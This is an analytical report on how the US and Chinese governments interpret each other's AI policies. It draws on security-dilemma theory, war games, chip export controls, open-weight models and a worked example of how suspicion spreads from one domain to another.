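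Leaders gave great weight to vivid personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking he would keep his word. Reagan became less suspicious of the Soviet Union as he got to know Mikhail Gorbachev. Carter's advisers drew different conclusions from the same events. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa as a sign of expansionist aims, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was much less alarmed.

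Intelligence agencies concentrated on the rival's military forces, which they had the staff and methods to count. This made them slower than Reagan to accept that Soviet aims were changing, since the Soviet Union still had an enormous arsenal. They had reason to be cautious, because a new Soviet leader could have used the same weapons differently.

An agency assessing China's AI programme would presumably count chips and data centres, while a president might rely more on impressions from a summit. Either kind of evidence could mislead, since similar data centres can serve different purposes and Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was disastrously wrong. But Yarhi-Milo's cases all come from two democracies, Britain and the United States, whose agencies were judging older kinds of threat and could count tanks and missiles. The cases don't show how Chinese leaders judge an American AI laboratory.

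A president's choice of advisers may also affect how he responds to a threat. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and two co-authors, 2024) analysed 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The study estimated how hawkish 1,134 decision-makers were and found that presidents chose conflict more often as hawks increasingly dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own leanings. But some presidents may have consulted more hawks because they already expected trouble.

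In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer drew on Cold War documents, an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of how people think, the language of American foreign policy elites and a case study of Reagan. Quick, intuitive judgement favoured Jervis's deterrence model, which emphasises standing firm, while careful thought tended towards diplomacy. They do not regard the intuition as a simple mistake, since retaliation may have protected people from attack for much of human history. The intuition could be more dangerous when officials have an hour to decide whether a failed power station is an accident or an AI-enabled attack.

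### What players do in a simulated crisis

For the war game in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played American officials advising the president in a fictional 2026 crisis, in which a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait meets many small Chinese militia vessels.

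In the first round, teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second round, the president had used the weapon regardless of what the team recommended, and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. In half of the possible scenarios, China sought to escalate, and in the other half it tried to preserve the status quo.

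Only China's posture had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. But with just 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect of the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. If 24 teams saw each version and about half would choose a particular action anyway, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 28 percentage points between the two groups.

About 94 per cent of teams that acted aggressively in the first round did so again in the second (margin of error roughly 86 to 100 per cent), compared with 65 per cent of teams that had first taken steps to calm the crisis (50 to 78 per cent). This fits the idea that people bring a general outlook to a crisis, though most of the calmer teams also turned to aggressive action later.

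The game contains a close example of Jervis's problem. The American teams knew that the misfire was an accident, but Chinese leaders, whom nobody played, would have had to decide whether to believe that with their own people dead or injured. Choices in the first round did not affect the second round's scenario, so no spiral could develop. In a briefing, the Hoover Institution (2023) asked players of what appears to be the same game to respect its structure even if parts of it seemed "counterintuitive or unrealistic".

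Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI language models simulate teams of players. The models agreed with the human teams on many actions, but telling them that all the players were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Their simulated discussions had little real disagreement. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, from 2024, and later models may simulate players better.

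That weakness would matter in exercises where AI plays the rival. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, had members of two House committees play the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes the exercise as a test of how American officials might respond to attacks on infrastructure. It may have been useful for that, but an agent trained on past attacks will probably behave like an attacker, so it cannot show whether Americans would misread a more defensive China.

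RAND's exercises have a similar limit. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants play senior American officials after a crisis involving advanced AI, in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. For a companion report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. One of the participants' main needs was to find out who was responsible, because officials in such a crisis have to know whether a rival acted before they can misjudge its intentions.

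In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, teams play governments such as China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. This resembles the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. But the game encourages players to take a decisive AI breakthrough seriously, and players lose nothing by starting a war. It shows that people can persuade themselves to launch such an attack, but it is weak evidence of how likely a real one is.

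### Where the findings agree and clash

The sources agree most strongly that people's existing outlook affects how they read a rival. This effect appears in the Knesset experiment, in the dispute between Brzezinski and Vance, and perhaps in the consistency of the war-game teams. It need not be irrational, as Jervis's rationalist critics would point out, but it makes one reassuring gesture unlikely to persuade everybody in a foreign government.

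The studies are less consistent about whether new evidence changes minds. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Kertzer and two co-authors (2025) tested how groups judge an adversary's resolve. Groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when they received new information. But the teams in Lamparth's game responded to China's posture, and Reagan changed his view of the Soviet Union.

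Part of the answer may be how clear the evidence is. Lamparth's teams learned that China was either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo, so they did not have to infer its aims from confusing signals. Reagan could meet Gorbachev repeatedly and compare his words with his actions, but the purpose of a new data centre is much less clear.

Researchers also disagree about which side in a race is more worrying. Intelligence Rising points to the government that is falling behind. *The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence that feeling powerful makes people rely more on gut feelings and prior beliefs, and so see more threats. The evidence includes experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and American documents from the Cold War. Leaders of rising states may therefore feel more fear than leaders of declining ones.

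Both findings could be right, since the game is about using force and the other study is about perceiving threats. A government that lost its lead in AI might be more tempted to attack, while one that gained a lead might become more suspicious of its rival's actions. In that case, closing the gap would not necessarily calm either side.

None of this research directly tests that possibility for AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that many claims about AI destabilising crises have had little testing. The most useful missing experiment would put Chinese and American officials on opposite sides of the same ambiguous AI crisis and record what each thought the other was trying to do.

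## How each government has read the other's AI moves

Officials, companies and scholars in both countries have been interpreting the other country's AI moves for about a decade, and their publications are a rough substitute for that experiment. The evidence is lopsided because Americans argue about China in open hearings and newspapers, whereas most accessible Chinese texts come from state media and from scholars who may be writing partly for their superiors. Even so, writers on the two sides often attribute opposite motives to the same act.

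### China's 2017 plan and what came before it

American accounts of the AI race usually begin in July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, but *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* starts earlier, with American moves. The study examined 140 articles from China's largest academic database, published between 1988 and 2022, whose titles contained the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military". Most of the authors were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined.

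Few Chinese strategists wrote about the subject before 2015. In late 2014, the American defence secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset, a strategy for keeping the country's military edge through new technology. Some Chinese strategists thought it was meant to strengthen deterrence, while others thought it was meant to preserve an advantage over China and Russia.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Se-dol at the board game Go. AlphaGo had no military purpose, but the most cited of the 140 articles was about how armies could use its methods. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University, who co-wrote that article, argued elsewhere that China could catch up in older kinds of military equipment but perhaps not in AI. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote, because a war might come first.

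The White House published two AI reports that year, and many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that Washington was about to make AI a national strategy. China's own plan, published the following July, was so similar to the American reports that some foreign analysts said Beijing was carrying out America's strategy.

The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030 and to integrate AI with the economy, society and national defence. One of its six main tasks was to bring civilian and military AI closer together, a policy that Americans call military-civil fusion. To Washington, the plan looked like the start of a contest. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, dates American fears of losing to China from the plan's publication. By 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was citing China's ambitions when he asked technology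 companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

This looks a lot like the start of a spiral, although the 140 articles are weaker evidence than they seem. They are not official policy, and people who write about military AI tend to favour it. Some also had an interest in raising the alarm. Wang Li, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up", worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. Most of the writers discussed narrowing the gap with the United States, but American readers had reason to notice that the plan's goal for 2030 was more ambitious than that.

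Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that Beijing was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. If so, some of the language that alarmed Americans was meant for a domestic audience. China may also have been less united than many American accounts assumed, because Beijing would not have needed to mobilise these groups if they were already doing what it wanted.

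### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, citing national security. Kot attributes the controls to the growing difficulty of telling China's civilian buyers from its military ones. Transformer reports that the administration was also motivated by a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That belief spread among senior officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2025, reporters who had interviewed Biden's top officials wrote that the administration had designed all its moves to stop China from getting ahead in AI.

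Xiao (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that China sees such measures as an attempt to contain its AI development, preserve American hegemony and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress.

Some Western writers also call the policy containment. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* uses the word in its Cold War sense of keeping important technology from a rival of nearly equal strength. Beijing therefore seems to have understood what the controls were supposed to do. The dispute is about the motive. Washington could want to hold China back because it fears what China would do with the chips or because it wants to stay ahead, and either motive would produce the same list of banned goods.

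China responded by trying harder to do without American technology. Phenomenal World (2025), an American magazine of political economy, judged that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. This is hard to test because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips.

### ChatGPT as seen from Beijing

ChatGPT's release alarmed Beijing, although it was a commercial product and the American government had not planned the release as a move against anyone. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), said the Chinese had begun to think they were catching up with the United States, or were even ahead, and that ChatGPT "shattered that perception".

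Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, identifies a second Chinese fear, that chatbots could threaten the security of the regime. The Chinese government controls what newspapers and websites may publish, but a chatbot composes new answers for each user, and its developer chooses its training data and which kinds of answers it is trained to give. In *A Reshaped World*, scholars at Huaqiao University in China similarly argued that whoever sets a chatbot's algorithms gains power over public discussion, and that this makes "ideological penetration" harder to notice. They also wrote that the United States has always linked leadership in AI to keeping its hegemony.

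In Zeng's account, Beijing responded by regulating generative AI to keep order at home while pushing to improve China's own systems. An American promise not to use AI in weapons would have done little to ease Beijing's fear for the regime, because the danger lay in what Chinese citizens might read. When a government treats control over information as part of its security, another country's ordinary commerce can threaten it. Some Americans now have a similar worry. CNAS warns that Chinese models align more closely with Communist Party ideology with each release, and that millions of people have already adopted software that carries it.

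### A call for a Manhattan Project, then DeepSeek

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme with the stated aim of reaching AGI first. The commission only advises Congress, but an analyst in Beijing could easily have mistaken the recommendation for government policy, much as the Allies mistook Foreign Minister Motono's views for Japan's in 1918. There is little evidence of how Chinese leaders interpreted the recommendation.

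According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American models and appeared to have needed far less computing power. A week later Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on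 AI, which Sacks believed had held American companies back.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's H800, a less capable chip that Nvidia had designed to sell legally in China. A House committee accused Nvidia of skirting export controls and asked whether banned chips were also reaching China through Singapore. Its members thought Congress should close the gaps in the controls. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI, and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate.

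Both governments therefore took the same chip as proof that their existing policies were right. Ordinary users were less interested in strategy. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, and Americans on Reddit talked about Nvidia's share price. DeepSeek's chief executive was less confident than Xinhua. An American supporter of the controls, quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, cited his complaint that "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

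### The Action Plan and the return of chip sales

The first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes American AI development as a race for global dominance. The plan proposes to win by removing regulations, building data centres faster and spreading American technology abroad. Xiao took it as a plan for beating China. By contrast, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, complained that the plan mentioned China only twice and thought it ignored Beijing's political goals. Xiao's reading is still reasonable, because the United States has no other serious competitor for dominance in AI.

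The plan's wording also affected arguments within China. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan appeared. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

At that conference, three days after the American plan was released, Premier Li Qiang presented China's own plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He described this as international cooperation, but Dodge and Hochberg call it a way for Beijing to set the rules. They note that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote that part of their paper.

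Washington then began to let China buy more advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. David Sacks's argument for such sales was competitive. He described winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Beijing was already wary of such purchases. In the summer of 2025, it had summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its chips, which the company denied. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, predicted that China would keep the chips out of government and defence purchases and push harder for self-sufficiency.

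Beijing's suspicion was well founded, since Sacks had said openly that he wanted China to stay dependent. American policy was also mixed. Zhang (2026) notes that on 30 April 2026, shortly before a meeting between the two presidents, the US Federal Communications Commission tightened its rules for electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing protested sharply. But CNAS found in June that Washington had sanctioned no Chinese AI developer since 2024.

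### Chinese open-weight models

By 2026, the American argument had shifted from what China could buy to the open models it was giving away. Liu and Widder report that Chinese state media described these models as a contribution to the world's programmers and a way through the American "technology blockade". Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to release them, since free or cheap models attract users.

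CNAS sees the same releases as a source of power for the Communist Party. It argues that countries and companies that rely on Chinese models give Beijing leverage over them and more openings for its spies, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report pointed to a more immediate danger, that anyone could use Zhipu's downloadable model to write exploits.

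Washington is alarmed by Chinese efforts to spread technology that others will depend on, though David Sacks wanted much the same for American chips. Neither government seems to regard its own efforts as threatening. Releasing an open model is an odd way to seek a decisive lead, because the rival can download it too. CNAS's worry about dependence therefore fits a long contest over markets and influence much better than a race to superintelligence.

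### A spiral between two frightened governments

Xiao believes the rivalry has many features of a security dilemma. No treaty or authority governs AI, each side doubts the other's intentions, and each protects itself in ways that leave both less secure. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States takes ever more aggressive steps to keep its technological lead, and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan.

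The sequence from the Third Offset to the chip controls supports this view. Chinese strategists cited American moves as reasons to act, and Americans then cited China's actions in the same way. Xiao therefore suggests that both governments agree on which areas of technology are too sensitive for cooperation and stop expanding those areas, keep official channels open in a crisis, and work together on AI safety.

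However, Xiao's evidence that both sides have become less secure is weak. It consists largely of surveys that found people around the world felt insecure at a time of wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Xiao also lists American hegemony among China's grievances. If Beijing objects to American leadership as such, greater trust would not settle the two governments' disagreement about who should lead.

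### A real conflict of aims

Dodge and Hochberg think this disagreement is the whole problem. They describe American and Chinese goals for the world order as "fundamentally at odds" and treat AI as a means of pursuing them. They argue that China favours international limits on AI partly because it expects American courts to enforce any treaty on American companies, while the Communist Party lets Chinese companies ignore it. They also think China is behind in AI, so a rule that slows everyone would help it catch up. They recommend denying China chips and other technology as broadly as possible and moving as fast as possible.

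They are right that a treaty nobody can check would favour the side more willing to cheat. They also have some evidence of hostile conduct. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which succeeded against roughly four. But governments that want only security also spy on each other, so the campaign does not show what China would do with a lead in AI.

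A more basic weakness in the argument about China's motives is that a country that is behind and wants only safety would also favour limits, because it would fear what the leader might do. If every Chinese offer of cooperation counts as a trick, nothing Beijing says can be evidence against the argument. Jervis identified this error in people who fit all new evidence to an old belief.

CNAS argues more broadly that the greatest risks of Chinese AI come from the political system behind it, because the party tolerates no independent centres of power and uses AI to strengthen its control at home and its influence abroad. Some of its evidence, however, concerns poor safeguards rather than the political system. It cites a CAISI finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, a weakness that also endangers DeepSeek's Chinese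 users. CNAS's claim that Chinese models are dangerous even if Beijing does nothing fits a security dilemma quite well, since it does not depend on Beijing's intentions.

Work by Qi, at Peking University, supports this diagnosis. Qi writes that the military AI competition "is not simply a 'security dilemma'", because both countries hope to use the technology to change the situation in their favour, not merely to keep what they have. Qi thinks this makes the competition more dangerous than an ordinary security dilemma, but still recommends regular talks and a channel for checking whether a strange event involving AI is an accident, an attack or a fake. A false alarm can harm both rivals even if their aims are incompatible, so some agreements could be worth making even if Dodge and Hochberg's diagnosis is largely correct.

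### A race promoted by Americans

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the US and China are both racing to build artificial general intelligence. The headline of his article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, adds that American companies are racing. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They suggest that some of these actors believe the story and that others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

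Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, lists companies that benefited. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on the Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead.

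The argument that America must beat China can support opposing policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls to beat China, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments and companies in both countries use the fear of falling behind to resist safety rules. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

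This is good evidence that companies had a motive to exaggerate, but their claims could still be true. The sources are also less independent than they look. The Transformer article is based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both his work and that paper. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of existing research, concludes that officials and policy experts largely drove the idea of an AI cold war because they saw AI as vital to national security. It attributes the claim that the idea serves commercial interests to critics.

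Chinese writers also made use of the race, as when Wang Li's article served a defence company's interests much as the newspaper advertisement served Scale AI's. The Chinese articles on military AI that followed the Third Offset came before most of the American lobbying. Americans may have invented the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, but China's military competition with the United States is real.

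### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Much of the confusion comes from treating several goals as one. China's government has said it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its army wants to catch up with the American army, but neither goal requires superintelligence.

Beijing's published plans point towards using AI throughout the economy. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread gradually through many industries. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that China is competing mainly through innovation and widely used platforms, and notes that the country accounts for 54 per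 cent of the world's industrial robot installations.

China's behaviour is roughly consistent with these plans. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

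Some evidence suggests that China may be racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. CNAS points out that the new five-year plan puts AI first on its list of frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and nuclear fusion. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

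The Chinese state was probably not running an all-out race to superintelligence by late 2026, although some Chinese companies would like to win one. It is much less clear whether the state was holding back by choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to stake everything on computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If the government held back for this reason, it might change its mind once it had the chips.

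Rendall and colleagues warn that China could also change its mind out of fear, feeling compelled to race if it came to believe that the United States was doing so. The American belief that China was racing would then have helped cause China to race.

### What would tell the three explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what China would do if its position improved.

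| | If China could freely buy advanced chips | If Chinese AI drew level with American AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Both governments mainly want safety** | Beijing becomes less alarmed, provided it trusts the offer | China still favours limits and sees less need to hurry |
| **Their aims conflict** | China uses the chips to seek a lead | China loses interest in limits |
| **Americans have largely imagined the race** | Most of the chips go to ordinary industry and services | Beijing's plans change little |

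The loosening of chip sales was a poor test of the first column. Washington kept conditions on the sales and said it wanted China to stay dependent, so Beijing would have reason to be cautious whether it wanted safety or supremacy. Sales without that stated aim would reveal more, especially if outsiders could see where the chips went. A few very large training projects under state direction would be strong evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, while chips spread across factories, hospitals and ordinary cloud services would be evidence against the view that China is racing to AGI.

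The second column may be easier to observe. Dodge and Hochberg attribute much of Beijing's enthusiasm for international rules to China being behind, so they should expect that enthusiasm to fade if the gap continues to close. Their account would be hard to maintain if China still supported limits after catching up and accepted inspections that also covered its own companies.

Private records would be better evidence than either. Researchers could check whether Chinese leaders, when discussing AI among themselves, talked mostly about American threats, their own ambitions or economic growth. They could also check whether American officials with no ties to the industry were as worried as officials who had such ties. But the records Yarhi-Milo used to study how British and American officials saw their rivals became available only decades after they were written, and Chinese archives may never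 be that open.

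## How suspicion passes from one domain to another

Suspicion spills over when a rival's conduct in one domain changes how a government interprets its conduct in another. An American official who decides that China's data centres are part of a bid for supremacy has also formed an opinion about China. The official may then become more suspicious of a new Chinese missile or a virus laboratory, though nothing about either has changed. A Chinese official who takes the US chip controls as proof of American hostility may likewise become more suspicious of American vaccine research.

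### Spillover, linkage and retaliation

Governments also connect separate issues on purpose. This practice, called linkage, makes a government's cooperation on one issue depend on what the other side does about another. In 1974, for example, the US Congress voted to deny the Soviet Union normal trade terms unless it let its citizens emigrate. Members of Congress used trade to press for a different emigration policy, and they could do so without suspecting anything about Soviet exports.

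Retaliation can cross domains too. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States cut grain sales and boycotted the Moscow Olympics. When a government threatens this kind of response in advance, strategists call it cross-domain deterrence. Biberman's *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* lists the term among the new concepts of a more divided world.

Biberman also describes a technical spillover, in which progress in one field makes weapons in another easier to build. In this view, AI-assisted gene editing and the design of new proteins are removing obstacles that once made biological weapons impractical. Better AI would then let a hostile laboratory do more, even if no one trusted its owner any less.

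| | What changes | What might reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Spillover of suspicion** | How a government interprets its rival's conduct | Better evidence about the rival's aims or conduct |
| **Linkage** | What a government demands before it cooperates | A concession on the linked issue |
| **Retaliation in another domain** | Where a government punishes an offence | An end to the offence |
| **Technical spillover** | What weapons a state or group could make | Safeguards on the technology |

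One event can trigger all four, and a government that confuses them may choose a useless remedy. For example, inspections will not satisfy a rival that is holding out for an end to arms sales, and a concession on those sales may do little to reassure a rival that now fears its opponent's laboratories.

### The inference in numbers

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is expansionist and a 70 per cent chance that it is a security seeker. The rival then starts a crash AI programme. The analyst believes that 80 per cent of expansionist states and 40 per cent of security seekers would do this in the rival's position.

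Out of 100 such rivals, 30 would be expansionist, and 24 of those would start the programme. Of the 70 security seekers, 28 would start it. Expansionists would therefore account for 24 of the 52 programmes, so an analyst who sees a rival start one should raise the estimated probability that it is expansionist from 30 to 46 per cent.

The rival also has a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses and admits no foreigners. The analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a laboratory would serve a weapons programme if the rival is expansionist, and a 5 per cent chance if it is a security seeker. Before the AI programme, the analyst would have put the overall chance at 18.5 per cent (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05). Afterwards, the estimate rises to 25.8 per cent (0.462 × 0.5 + 0.538 × 0.05).

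The analyst's suspicion of the laboratory has risen by about 40% without any new biological evidence. This is not a mistake, since refusing to change the estimate would have meant ignoring relevant information. The spread of suspicion therefore does not by itself show that anyone is being paranoid.

How far suspicion should spread depends on how much can be learned about the rival's aims from the AI programme, and on how much those aims affect the use of the laboratory. Here the programme raised the probability of expansionism by about 16 percentage points, and the effect of the rival's aims on the laboratory's use is the 45-point gap between 50 and 5 per cent. The rise of 7.3 points is the product of these two figures, so if either were zero, suspicion would not spread from one domain to the other.

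A second analyst thinks that only 10 per cent of security seekers would start a crash AI programme, so the news raises this analyst's probability of expansionism to 77 per cent and suspicion of the laboratory to 39.8 per cent. A third thinks both kinds of state are equally likely to start one, so this analyst's suspicion of the laboratory stays at 18.5 per cent. All three analysts began with the same opinion of the rival and know the same facts about the laboratory, so their suspicions of it differ only because they disagree about why states build AI.

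The security dilemma bears on that disagreement because a state may seek a lead in AI out of fear. Katzke and Futerman argue that any government that expects superintelligence to be decisive would want such a lead. If so, a crash programme is weak evidence of expansionist aims, and an official who takes the dilemma seriously should let less suspicion spread to other domains. An official who makes Acheson's mistake of assuming the rival knows it has nothing to fear will see no innocent reason for the programme and end up close to the second analyst's view.

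The link between expansionist aims and biological weapons can also be weak, because only some expansionist ambitions would give a state a reason to break the BWC. A government might want to dominate the world's AI markets and still regard biological weapons as useless or repugnant. If the chance that the laboratory serves weapons were 10 per cent for an expansionist and 5 per cent for a security seeker, the AI programme would raise suspicion only from 6.5 to 7.3 per cent.

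Reassuring evidence in one domain should also reduce suspicion in the other. If the rival could have started a crash AI programme but did not, the first analyst's estimate that it is expansionist should fall to 12.5 per cent, and suspicion of the laboratory to 10.6 per cent. An analyst is biased if the start of an AI programme makes them more worried about laboratories but the absence of one does not make them less worried. Jervis's observation that leaders learn little from quiet events suggests that this bias is common.

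Bias can also enter when analysts start treating a suspicion as a fact. Suppose the first analyst's colleagues stop saying that the laboratory has a 25.8 per cent chance of serving weapons and start calling it a weapons site. A confirmed weapons site would be strong evidence of expansionism and would raise that estimate from 46 to about 90 per cent, but nobody has confirmed this one. The colleagues have used the AI programme as evidence against the laboratory and then the laboratory as evidence against the rival, which will make the rival's next AI project look even more suspicious.

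These probabilities are invented, and no government is likely to know the real ones. A more practical question is whether leaders apply judgements from one dispute to another at all.

### Do reputations travel?

Scholars have mostly studied this problem through reputations for resolve, or others' beliefs about how far a state will risk war to get its way. Thomas Schelling argued during the Cold War that a retreat anywhere would invite Soviet challenges elsewhere. President Truman justified fighting in Korea in similar terms.

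Later researchers searched the historical record for such inferences and found few. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in peripheral regions. Daryl Press studied Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War. He found no evidence that they predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down, and concluded that power and the interests at stake explained crises better.

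Press's finding challenges the idea of spillover. If leaders judge a rival by what it can do and what it stands to gain in the matter at hand, they should infer little about its biological laboratories from its AI programme.

Mercer is the other leading sceptic, but his argument leaves room for suspicion to spread. In *Reputation and international politics*, he tested deterrence theory against social psychology in a series of crises before the First World War, and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argued that people explain an adversary's behaviour differently depending on whether they like that behaviour. They attribute backing down to circumstances, so the adversary gets no reputation for weakness, but they attribute standing firm to its character, which they expect to show up in other disputes too. By the same reasoning, a state's hostile acts in one domain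 would make others suspicious of it in another, while its conciliatory acts would not reassure them.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argued that the sceptics were wrong to look for the effects of reputation in the records of crises. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already factored a rival's past behaviour into their view of its interests, and they talk mainly about the latest news. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister believed that Britain would not fight, because it had chosen to negotiate over Suez and Rhodesia. Britain did fight, but a historian who read only the records of the crisis would have missed why he expected otherwise.

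Suspicion of a laboratory would probably form in the same way, in routine intelligence estimates written years before any emergency.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001 to test the effect of reputation. A country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Challenges from countries that had taken no part in the earlier dispute also became more likely, by about 60 per cent. Replacing the leader who had backed down did not erase this effect.

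The effect was much weaker between different kinds of issue. A country that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year. Yielding over something else had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, which could have been due to chance. AI and biological weapons differ at least as much as most of these issues do, which gives some reason to expect only modest spillover between them.

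These results are about resolve, however, and a state can be resolute without being aggressive. In a reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo on the national security website War on the Rocks, one sceptic accepted that a country's record probably influences potential adversaries, but rejected the conclusion that Washington must intervene in one country to coerce another.

*How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade cooperation* (Schweinberger, 2022) reports surveys of 4,181 people in the United States and China. In one experiment, respondents chose between pairs of proposed trade agreements with partners whose past conduct varied. Americans chose an agreement about 58 per cent of the time when the partner had kept its trade promises and about 44 per cent of the time when it had broken them, a gap of 14 points. The gap was about ten points for promises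 on military affairs and about nine for those on human rights. Promises about culture and the environment made no clear difference.

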